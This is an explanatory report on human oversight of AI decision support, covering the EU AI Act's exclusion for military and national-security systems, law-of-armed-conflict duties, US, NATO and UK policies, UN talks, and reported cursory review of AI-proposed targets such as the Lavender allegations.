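All these calculations require knowing which outputs were wrong. In recruitment, it is often impossible to tell whether an applicant was wrongly rejected. Langer and colleagues also point out that definitions of fairness can conflict, so a shortlist may meet one definition and fail another. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the standard for a right outcome can change over time.

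People can disagree about who is best for a job, which limits what tests can show. But many of a tool's errors are factual, such as overlooking a forklift licence, confusing two people with the same surname or transcribing "managed" as "damaged". An employer can plant such errors and count how many the reviewers catch, without having to define merit. For harder judgements, several experienced recruiters can assess each case blind, and the employer can use only the cases on which they agree. This excludes the most contentious cases, so the results will probably overstate how well reviewers perform.

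An employer can also measure the tool's influence without knowing which decisions are correct. It could give two groups of recruiters the same invented application, showing one group a score of 85 and the other a score of 45. If 80% of the first group invite the applicant and only 30% of the second do, the score is changing many of the recruiters' decisions. A similar comparison, with a man's name on one copy and a woman's on the other, can reveal discrimination by the recruiters themselves.

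A test that uses obvious errors gives stronger evidence when reviewers fail it than when they pass. A recruiter who doesn't notice that a candidate lacks the required forklift licence will probably miss subtler mistakes too, but one who does notice may still accept a ranking that undervalues years of part-time work.

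## How far the AI Act reaches into defence

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. These systems are exempt from the human oversight requirements of Article 14, the bans on certain AI practices, the transparency duties and the duty to support AI literacy. From December 2027, an employer that ranks job applicants with AI will have to assign people who can overrule the ranking, but the Act places no such duty on an army whose software proposes targets.

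### What Article 2(3) says

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* gives the full wording of the exclusion. The Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law and does not affect member states' competences concerning national security. It also excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as their supply or use serves "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes. Systems that are not supplied in the EU are excluded too if their output is used there exclusively for these purposes. A European headquarters could therefore receive target analyses from a system running in the United States without bringing that system under the Act.

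The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* confirm that whether the Act applies in defence depends only on the purpose or use of the AI system, not on the type of organisation. The Act therefore does not cover a private contractor's use of AI to analyse satellite images for an army, but it does cover a defence ministry's use of AI to score applicants for a bookkeeping job.

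Because of the words "in so far", the same product can fall under the Act for one customer and outside it for another. A system designed for soldiers comes under the Act when firefighters use it, while one designed for offices falls outside it when a general staff uses it to plan operations. The European Commission's website describes the exempt systems more loosely, as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes, which would give the wrong answer in both cases.

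Recital 24 explains what happens when the purpose changes:

- If an organisation uses a military system for something else, even temporarily, the Act applies. That organisation should make sure the system complies.
- If a provider offers a system for both military and civilian purposes, the Act applies and the provider should make sure it complies. Armed forces can still use the system for military purposes outside the Act.
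- If armed forces use a civilian system for military purposes, that use is outside the Act, whether or not they modify the system.

A recital helps to interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself. The binding rule is probably Article 25, under which an organisation that changes a system's purpose can become its provider. The rule covers systems already on the market or in service that nobody has classified as high-risk, which seems to include excluded military systems.

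### Military purposes and national security

The recital justifies the two exclusions differently. It bases the military and defence exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which protects national responsibilities, and on the fact that defence policy is subject to public international law. It treats international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. For the national security exclusion, it also cites Article 4(2), which makes national security each member state's sole responsibility, along with the operational needs of national security work and the national rules that govern it.

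International law therefore supports only the military exclusion. The law of armed conflict normally does not apply when an intelligence service uses AI to watch people in its own country, and for such surveillance the recital refers only to whatever national rules exist.

The Act defines neither "national security" nor "military purposes". For national security, the European Commission uses the CJEU's definition, which covers activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures or directly threaten society, the population or the state. Road safety and the administration of justice fall outside it. "Military purposes" has no comparable definition. While lawmakers were drafting the Act, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* raised the case of soldiers who use remote biometric identification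 on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission. The final text does not specify whether such use has a military or a humanitarian purpose.

The Act covers police work, even when it concerns threats to public security, and the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's border agency. Some intelligence services also investigate crimes, and the European Commission says in its draft classification guidelines that a system for that work can be high-risk. If a provider supplies one system to both police and intelligence services for a listed law enforcement use, the system is high-risk, but the intelligence services have no deployer duties. Their analysts would get the same stop button as police officers, but the Act would not require anyone to train them to use it.

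### Five cases

| Case | Does the Act apply? | Is the use high-risk? | Who must act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting aid used only by armed forces | No | No | Nobody, while the use stays military |
| The same data-fusion software sold to border police | Yes | Yes, if it assesses or detects people | The vendor, before the sale |
| Defence ministry's recruitment tool | Yes for civilian posts, unclear for soldiers | Yes, if it evaluates applicants | The vendor, or the ministry if it extends a military-only tool |
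| Civilian language model adapted for a military staff | Not to the military use | No | Nobody, until the staff uses it for civilian work |
| Military system lent to civil protection | Yes | Yes, if it helps to decide where help goes first | The organisation that uses it for civil protection |

#### The targeting aid

A company that sells data-fusion software to an army for proposing targets has no duties under the Act, so it does not need to design the screen for effective oversight or document how an officer can reject a proposed target.

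Annex III does not list military targeting, so lawmakers would probably have to add it, as well as delete Article 2(3), before Article 14 applied to it.

#### The border police

Once the vendor also offers the software to border police, it is the provider of what the European Commission calls a dual-use system and must make that system comply with the AI Act. Whether the system is high-risk depends on its output. In its border-control examples, the Commission treats a system as high-risk if it gives a named traveller a risk score or triggers a patrol by detecting people approaching a border. A system that finds migration trends without identifying anyone is not high-risk.

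A small difference in what the software does can decide whether it is high-risk. If it detects that a car took unusually long between two points and sends the car for a technical inspection, it falls outside the list of high-risk uses. If it reports the driver as a likely irregular migrant on the same evidence, it is high-risk, even if an officer makes the final assessment. A vendor also can't avoid the high-risk category by leaving the last step to simpler software. When a system calculates overstay rates for each route and fixed rules apply those rates to named travellers, the Commission treats the combination as high-risk.

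Data-fusion software is useful because it links separate items about the same person or vehicle, so a version for border police will often be high-risk. If the army gave the border police its own copy instead, they would have to make sure it complied with the Act.

#### The ministry's recruitment tool

A defence ministry that uses AI to rank applicants for civilian jobs is a deployer like any other employer, because hiring a bookkeeper, for example, is not a military purpose even if the job is with the army.

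It is harder to tell whether the Act covers systems that select soldiers, because neither the Act nor the draft guidelines settle where selecting personnel stops being part of defence. The European Commission lists as high-risk a system that measures the eyesight and reaction speed of candidate pilots for passenger flights and decides who is eligible. An air force could use the same system to select fighter pilots, and could argue that choosing who flies in combat is a military purpose. That argument is weaker when an army is selecting cooks.

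The vendor can avoid most of this uncertainty by also selling the tool to civilian employers, since it then has to comply with the Act and the ministry gets a product with oversight measures built in. A tool built only for selecting soldiers has no such measures, and the ministry would have to add them itself if it later used the tool for civilian applicants.

#### The adapted language model

If a company adapts a civilian language model to summarise reports and draft options for a military staff, the staff's use is outside the Act, however small the changes. The developer of the original model keeps its duties for the civilian market, because the Act's exclusion for exclusively military use covers AI systems and does not mention general-purpose AI models.

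The developer's own terms may then be the strictest civilian rules that still apply. In *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Besliu (2026) reports that Anthropic resisted Pentagon pressure to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But a developer can change its terms, and a military customer can choose another supplier.

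The exclusion no longer applies if the staff uses the model for purposes other than military, defence or national security. An officer who asked it to rank applicants for a civilian post would be using it for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk, and the armed forces would have to make sure that the model complied with the Act.

#### The loan to civil protection

If an army lends a civil protection agency software for analysing drone images during a flood, the software falls under the Act. This applies even to a three-day loan, because Recital 24 covers temporary use. The European Commission says that compliance must be verified before such use begins.

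Software is high-risk if it evaluates emergency calls or helps decide where rescuers go first. For example, the European Commission considers a wildfire system that recommends how to allocate staff high-risk, even though people make the decisions. The Commission would exempt a system that combines data from responders, drones and sensors to show a commander casualties' locations and body temperatures, as long as it does not rank the casualties. Forecasting which areas will flood is not on the list of high-risk uses.

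Few agencies could complete a conformity assessment during a flood. They could agree in advance with the army to switch off any function that sets priorities, so that the software gives the commander a map but no advice. They should also agree on who is responsible. Under Recital 24, this seems to be the organisation that uses the system, but an army that supplies software to an agency for its first civilian use might be putting it into service, which would make the army the provider. If army operators ran the software themselves, the Act would still apply, because flood rescue is a civilian purpose whoever carries it out.

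### The dispute over the exclusion

The strongest legal argument for the exclusion is that the EU has limited powers. Most of the Act rests on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, which is a poor basis for regulating how an army fights. Article 14 is also poorly suited to weapons because it aims to minimise risks to health and safety, whereas a targeting aid helps soldiers use force. Unlike a product law, rules made for armed conflict can distinguish lawful from unlawful harm.

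Supporters add that military AI is already subject to some rules. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that procurement, certification and operational standards are already "de facto mandatory" for defence systems. This reasonably answers the claim that armies buy whatever they like, but it doesn't show that the standards test whether an officer can catch the software's mistakes.

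Critics worry most about military systems that later enter civilian use. A developer may have trained such a system on classified data, or on data that people never agreed to provide. Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi, a digital rights organisation, argues that checking the system when it reaches the civilian market is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected the data or what assumptions it made.

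In law, the change-of-purpose rule answers this objection, because a former military system has to meet the same requirements as any other. The practical problem remains that a border agency that inherits the system needs to tell its officers when the output is unreliable, but the people who know may be bound by secrecy. If the agency can't get that information, the system should fail the assessment, but the agency will already have the software and a reason to use it.

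The other main objection is that the term "national security" is too vague. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law pointed to Pegasus, spyware that its maker presented as a national security product and that police forces allegedly also used. It argued that nobody can say in advance that a technology will serve only national security, since developers do not build separate systems for drug investigations and bomb threats.

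It wanted to limit the military exclusion to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy, and wanted no blanket exemption for national security. Lawmakers instead widened the exclusion. The Commission's original proposal excluded only systems for military purposes, the Council added national security during the negotiations, and the exclusion in the final text also covers defence and private operators.

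Vagueness is a better argument against the national security exclusion than against the military one. It is usually clear whether soldiers are using a system in an operation. But when a government monitors a protest movement, that government is the first to judge whether the surveillance protects the state or merely public order.

### Could the Court narrow the exception?

Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that the exclusion in Article 2(3) may be narrower than its wording suggests. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the CJEU held that EU law still applied to national laws requiring telecommunications companies to retain their customers' data, because the state was imposing obligations on private companies. On this reading, only purely governmental activities fall outside EU law. Because Article 2(3) also excludes private operators, the post considers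 it arguably contrary to the Court's case law, which the post ranks above the Act.

The argument has a weak point. The Court said that a member state cannot make EU law inapplicable just by invoking national security, but EU lawmakers themselves wrote the exclusion in Article 2(3). To apply the Act to private operators covered by that exclusion, the Court would have to disregard the words "regardless of the type of entity", or find that the treaties or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights require the Act to cover them.

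The Court could more easily narrow the exception through its definition of national security. The Court distinguishes a serious threat that is present or foreseeable from the general and permanent risk of crime and disorder, which belongs to public security. It could use this distinction against a government that labelled routine border checks as national security. The distinction is less useful to a vendor, who has to know whether the Act applies before selling a system but cannot predict how serious the threat will be when a customer uses it.

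The case law may have more effect through data protection law. The GDPR also excludes national security, but Verfassungsblog argues that it still applies when a system relies on personal data that private companies originally collected. An agency could then be exempt from Article 14 but still subject to the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions. The European Convention on Human Rights, unlike the GDPR, has no general exclusion for national security.

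Verfassungsblog expects few companies to build separate systems for national security, because complying with the Act once may be cheaper than maintaining two versions. This is plausible for surveillance software, which police forces also buy, but less so for military software now that European governments are spending much more on defence.

### What EU defence funding requires

The EU does set a condition on human control when it funds military research. The European Defence Fund supports joint research and development by companies and institutes from several countries. In April 2026 the Commission announced €1.07 billion for 57 more projects, according to CMS's *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026).

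Clapp (2025) explains in *Defence and artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that any project involving autonomous weapons must include meaningful human control. The European Defence Fund should not pay for lethal autonomous weapons that select and attack people without such control. It may still pay for early-warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes, so a system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person could react might qualify.

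The condition applies to the funding, not to later use. A government can still use its own money to develop a weapon that lacks meaningful human control. No EU institution has the authority to track funded systems after a project ends. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the Fund is a research and development instrument and "does not go further than that".

Much of the AI that the Fund supports is advisory and may never trigger the condition. For example, CMS describes IntSen2, a project that uses AI to support intelligence from satellite images. Such a system does not select or engage anyone, even if its output leads an officer to order a strike. A targeting aid comes closer to triggering the condition, but its developer can say that an officer makes every decision. Clapp notes that the definition of meaningful human control remains contentious, so it is unclear whether an officer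 who approves each proposal within seconds would satisfy the condition.

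## Human review in military decision support

The AI Act excludes military use, so Article 14 does not protect people whom an army's intelligence-fusion tool proposes as targets. An officer who receives such a proposal must still exercise judgement under the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. States wrote that law long before AI and addressed it to the people who carry out attacks, so it contains little about how engineers should design software. Armed forces also set their own policies, which do cover design, but the best-known American policy excludes most tools that only advise.

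### What the law requires of a commander

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions has the most detailed rules on attacks. All EU member states and the United Kingdom are parties to it. The United States and Israel are not, but both accept that customary law binds them to similar core duties, even if they dispute some details.

The duty of distinction in Article 48 requires armed forces to direct their operations only against military objectives. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat them as one. The intelligence-fusion tool produces likelihoods, but these may not measure what the officer must legally decide. A "90% match" could mean that two images show the same truck, but the officer still has to decide what the driver is using it for.

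Under the rule of proportionality in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but it cannot calculate whether their deaths would be excessive. The Protocol gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and the advantage depends on a plan that may not be included in the software's data.

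Article 57, on precautions, comes closest to a duty of review. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. When it ratified the Protocol, the UK declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations.

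A commander may rely on the tool's recommendation, as commanders have always acted on reports from scouts and analysts. Commanders are legally judged on the information reasonably available at the time, so a mistaken recommendation does not by itself make an attack unlawful. But a recommendation does not replace verification. If the truck is parked and a drone is already overhead, ten more minutes of video are probably feasible, however high the tool's score, but they may not be if the truck is about to fire rockets at a town.

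The duty also depends on what the commander knows about the tool. An officer who has learned that it mistakes ambulances for vans at dusk cannot reasonably rely on it to identify a van at dusk. An officer who was never told is less to blame, although the state remains responsible for how it trains and equips its forces. Sharing responsibility can also leave a target unexamined, because an analyst who confirms it may expect the commander to examine it, while the commander assumes that the analyst already has.

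Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful to use. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers a tool that only proposes targets. If it does, the check is the nearest equivalent to a provider's assessment under the AI Act, except that the state examines its own system and rarely publishes the result.

### American, NATO and British rules

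The most widely quoted policy standard comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons. It requires the designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

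"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every case. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the ambiguity of the directive's 2012 version. Some flexibility is sensible, since a ship's missile defences may have seconds to react while a planned strike can take days. But an inspector cannot tell from the word when an officer's judgement has fallen short.

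The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". It still covers some advice, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that identify possible targets and point them out to an operator. The directive therefore covers software in an armed drone that highlights a vehicle for the drone's pilot. It probably does not cover software at a headquarters that highlights the same vehicle for a commander who will then choose an aircraft, unless the department counts that software as part of a weapon system.

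The directive may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, which retells a Washington Post report. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The relevant sections cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they could apply to more systems than the directive does, depending on which systems the final text treats as relevant.

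The Pentagon has broader guidance in a 2021 memo, which set out six tenets of responsible AI for its projects, including verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of ten projects, among them tools for identifying targets and supporting tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use. Some projects were at an early stage, so these gaps may close. But the office that teaches staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

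NATO's 2021 AI strategy adopted six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to AI applications generally, so they cover the intelligence-fusion tool even if it is not considered a weapon. Governability includes appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are political commitments and do not specify how long an officer should have for each proposal or how many errors a review should catch.

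The UK's rules are the most detailed of these for AI that only advises. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, governs AI across the ministry. It implements the principles of a 2022 policy that requires the ministry to clearly establish human responsibility for AI systems and define how people will control them throughout their lifecycle. Senior officers are accountable for responsible AI in each part of the organisation. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the 2022 policy separately requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American wording.

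| Text | Does it cover tools that only advise? | What it requires of human oversight | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon system | Appropriate levels of human judgement over force | Binding within the department |
| US responsible AI tenets | Yes | Oversight, verification and monitoring | Guidance in a memo |
| NATO principles | Yes | Clear human responsibility and a way to deactivate | Political commitment |
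| UK JSP 936 | Yes | Clear responsibility and defined means of control | Binding within the ministry |

None of these texts gives the person affected a right to complain or demand an explanation. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, says that formal doctrine does not yet provide the procedures units need for AI targeting, and offers five drafts. A written procedure may matter more to a junior officer on a night shift than the wording of the principles.

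### Meaningful human control

Campaigners proposed "meaningful human control" as a standard for autonomous weapons in about 2013, but states have never agreed on a definition. The British organisation Article 36, which popularised the phrase, listed four elements of such control in 2016. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user should have accurate information about the technology, the intended outcome and the setting. Someone should be able to judge and intervene in time, and someone should be accountable.

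The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more theoretical definition in 2018. A system is under meaningful human control if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and if its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands its capabilities and their own responsibility for its effects. An officer who approves a target without understanding how the tool found it would satisfy a rule requiring human approval, but would not provide the understanding this definition requires.

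Both definitions could apply to advice, but most proposed rules begin by defining a kind of weapon. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes autonomous weapons as ones that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Suppose a tool nominates a building, an officer approves it after fifteen seconds, and a crew fires a guided missile at the coordinates. The tool applies no force and the missile goes where the crew sends it, so neither is an autonomous weapon under that definition, even though the officer may have contributed almost nothing to the choice of building.

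A fifteen-second approval is arguably not human intervention, in which case the tool and the missile together form an autonomous weapon. This is a reasonable interpretation given the purpose of a rule on autonomous weapons, but a government that wants to keep its targeting software can cite the officer's signature as evidence of human intervention. A rule governing decisions to use force would avoid this problem, but it would be much harder to negotiate because it would bring ordinary staff work and intelligence analysis into an arms control treaty. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, notes that autonomous weapons are only a small, though important, subset of military AI.

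### The UN talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties take decisions by consensus. An expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the previous month, had welcomed the draft as a record of where states were converging.

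American and Russian diplomats then removed several provisions in about 15 hours of closed talks, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which also retells Washington Post reporting. One provision would have required a person to check certain AI-identified military targets before a strike. Others would have required weapons to work predictably and reliably, and users to consider ethics. The text was only a draft, and the account relies on three people familiar with the talks. The deleted check mattered for advisory systems because it covered target identification, so it might have applied to some tools that a definition of autonomous weapons leaves out.

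In November, the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules relatively soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement". Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that campaigners complained of a "watered-down mandate".

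The consensus rule makes a strict treaty unlikely in this forum, since one opponent can block it. States could negotiate elsewhere. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. Negotiating elsewhere would produce a treaty sooner but might leave out the armies with the most advanced targeting software.

### Lavender and the twenty-second review

The most detailed public allegations about review of AI-generated targets concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said a system called Lavender analysed surveillance data on people in Gaza and rated how likely each was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that early in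 the war it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

The officers said the army approved wide use of the system after a manual check of several hundred cases found it about 90% accurate. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day, with "zero added-value" beyond approving them. Reviewers reportedly checked mainly that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in those roles. Officers also said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

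The Israeli military rejected this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules. It also denied that it carries out strikes when the expected civilian harm is excessive.

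The officers are anonymous, and the public has no logs, error data or audit to check their claims. It is unclear how many targets were reviewed for only 20 seconds, how long the practice lasted, and whether someone else checked the same targets before a strike. The 90% figure comes from an internal sample and depends on how the checkers decided who was a militant.

In both accounts, software cross-references intelligence on suspected militants and a person approves the target. That makes the software an advisory system, whether one calls it AI or a database. The accounts disagree about whether the person examined any independent evidence, so knowing that a human was in the loop doesn't help to decide between them.

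If the officers' account is accurate, the review was nominal for these targets. Confirming that a person is male cannot establish that he is a combatant, since most men in Gaza are civilians. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each of 36 targets would finish a day's review in 12 minutes, so it would be hard to argue that nobody had time for further checks. If the system was wrong about one person in ten, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 errors. This is not an estimate of mistaken deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

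### American targeting in 2026

The Washington Post reported that American forces used Anthropic's AI in targeting nearly 1,000 sites in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Outlets relaying the report differ on what the AI did: Fakti.bg says it helped detect and destroy the targets, while RTVI mentions only identifying them, which would make its role advisory.

The number alone does not show that review was nominal. Reviewing 1,000 targets for an hour each would take 125 analysts eight hours, which a large military can manage. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets well before the war. Judging the review would require knowing how much time analysts had for the targets the software proposed that day, and how many of those they rejected.

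American doctrine anticipates a smaller role for people. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June, describes a revised targeting manual that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The manual contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This change would move officers from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The manual adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

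The manual also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, adds that the manual warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This can be consistent with the manual, because the official described present systems and the manual's chapter is about future ones. The official's answer does not specify how much work the human does.

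On 25 June, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. Its chief AI officer promised commanders faster access to better information, with human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. If several agents gather the evidence, assess it and suggest a strike, the commander's judgement will depend on whether they still have access to the original images and reports.

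### AI companies and defence ministries

Companies that supply these models have tried to set their own limits, as Anthropic did when it resisted the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The June memorandum strengthened the government's position in such disputes. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can prevent the use of military AI, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers for up to a year.

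In *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring reads this as an order to terminate contracts with companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's text is somewhat narrower, since it requires a repeated pattern of conduct. A company could argue that declining to offer a use at the outset differs from disabling a tool that soldiers already depend on. How agencies apply the memorandum will matter more than this distinction.

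Armed forces and AI developers both have serious arguments about whether a developer should be able to refuse military uses of its model. A commander cannot rely on a tool that a supplier might switch off during a battle, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how armed forces fight. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails, and its warnings carry much less weight if it cannot refuse uses it considers unsafe.

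However, the dispute has mostly concerned autonomous weapons and surveillance, not the quality of advice. A company could keep its prohibition on autonomous weapons and still supply a model that nominates hundreds of targets a day to an officer who approves them all. To address this problem, a contract would have to cover matters such as access to the underlying evidence, error testing and the number of proposals per reviewer. Such terms could partly draw on the White House memorandum. It requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, and it orders training on the limits of AI and common methods for testing it. These provisions apply to AI across national security, including tools that only advise.

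### Article 14(4) as a yardstick

Article 14(4) has no legal force here, but the five abilities it lists for overseers are still useful for checking the intelligence-fusion tool. Romansky argues that drawing on civilian rules is possible and even necessary, because armed forces buy much of the same technology and use the same techniques when they develop their own. The list applies reasonably well to an officer, except where secrecy, speed or irreversible harm interferes.

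#### Understanding a system that relies on secrets

The officer needs to know what the tool does badly. A tool trained on images of open desert, for example, might be unreliable in a crowded town. Monitoring is harder than in recruitment because the opponent adapts. If fighters start moving supplies in delivery vans, the tool may miss these vans for weeks and then, after an update, begin to flag ordinary delivery vans.

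Secrecy can keep reviewers from seeing the information they need to judge the output. The tool may combine a drone image, an intercepted call and an informant's report into one score, while the officer has clearance to see only the image and the score. The officer cannot tell whether the call and the informant are independent sources. If the informant was the person on the phone, the tool has counted one source twice. An army can reduce the problem without revealing names by marking which items share an origin and having someone with full clearance review the rest. Romansky adds that the opacity of the models and their military importance both encourage secrecy, so outside scrutiny is unlikely to make up for weak internal checks.

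#### Interpreting a score

A tool's output is difficult to interpret correctly when it searches a large population for a few fighters. Suppose it checks 100,000 men, of whom 2,000 are fighters, and flags 95% of the fighters and 2% of the civilians. It would flag 1,900 fighters and 1,960 civilians, so more than half of the men on the list would be civilians. An officer who sees only "95% detection" may treat each flag as nearly certain. The display should show how often flags of this kind have turned out to be right, provided that the army has a trustworthy way to find out.

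Mistakes in military decision support often go undetected. People who have been killed cannot correct errors in their files, and an army that records everyone it kills as a fighter will conclude that its tool is always right. Without independent investigation of strikes, these records can make the tool worse over time.

#### Overriding at speed

Officers need to be aware of automation bias at least as much as recruiters do. Even trained doctors with time to think accepted planted errors, and an officer may have only minutes. An officer who rejects a correct proposal may see their own soldiers die that evening, while one who accepts a wrong proposal may never learn of the mistake. This pushes officers towards accepting proposals, even in an army that formally lets every officer disagree.

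In air defence, the time available for review depends on how soon an incoming missile will arrive. For a planned strike on a house, the deadline may come from a daily quota that a headquarters chose. An army should not use the urgency of air defence to justify short reviews of planned strikes. One workable rule would set a minimum review time for each type of attack and require a named commander to record why a particular case could not wait.

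#### Reversing a strike, and stopping the advice

The ability to reverse an output helps only before the weapon strikes, because deaths can't be reversed. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is a better guide. It implies that corrections to the tool's picture must reach the crew, who can't act on a warning that stops at headquarters. Withdrawing a proposal should also withdraw every copy the tool has already sent to other units.

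A stop procedure is more complicated here than for a ranking tool. The same software may propose targets and show where hospitals and refugees are, so turning it off entirely could make the next attack more dangerous for civilians. The safe state is probably a map that keeps protected sites and raw reports but removes the proposed targets and scores. Under the American memorandum, the armed forces must control the stop procedure themselves, because the vendor may not have the power to disable the system.

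### Whether faster advice leads to better precautions

Supporters of AI in targeting argue that it can reduce civilian harm, and the White House memorandum cites precise operations that minimise such harm as a benefit of AI. Article 57 supports this argument. If software can check a proposed target against a list of protected sites in a second, that check becomes feasible, and a commander who has the software has little excuse for skipping it. Faster analysis can also reveal that a family has returned to a house, or give planners time to choose a smaller bomb. Slower intelligence is not necessarily safer, since an army that can't locate a rocket launcher may shell the whole area around it.

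In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. After 20 hours, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, the platoon's snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting a machine make the decision, particularly in ground combat, where the meaning of people's actions depends heavily on context.

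Every source Ramos had pointed the same way, so a tool that only added them up would have made the platoon leader more confident in the mistake. A tool that looked for evidence against the attack, such as the last known position of friendly troops, could have prevented the mistake. For precautions in attack, showing where the evidence conflicts may be more useful than the single clear picture that designers of fusion tools usually promise.

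The opposing argument is that armies will use faster advice to attack more targets rather than spend the saved time on checking. Suppose six analysts each work ten hours a day, and every target takes four hours to research and one hour to check. They can process 12 targets a day. A tool then cuts the research to 12 minutes per target.

| Targets per day | Time to check each one |
|---|---|
| 12, without the tool | 1 hour |
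| 12, with the tool | 4 hours 48 minutes |
| 50, with the tool | 1 hour |
| 200, with the tool | 6 minutes |

The army can attack up to 50 targets a day without checking each one less carefully. Beyond that, every additional target takes time from the others. If 10% of the tool's proposals are wrong, and analysts catch 80% of errors when they have an hour per target but only 30% when they have six minutes, then one wrong target a day gets through at 50 targets and 14 get through at 200. These rates are invented, but more wrong targets would still get through at 200 with other rates, as long as hurried analysts catch a smaller share of errors.

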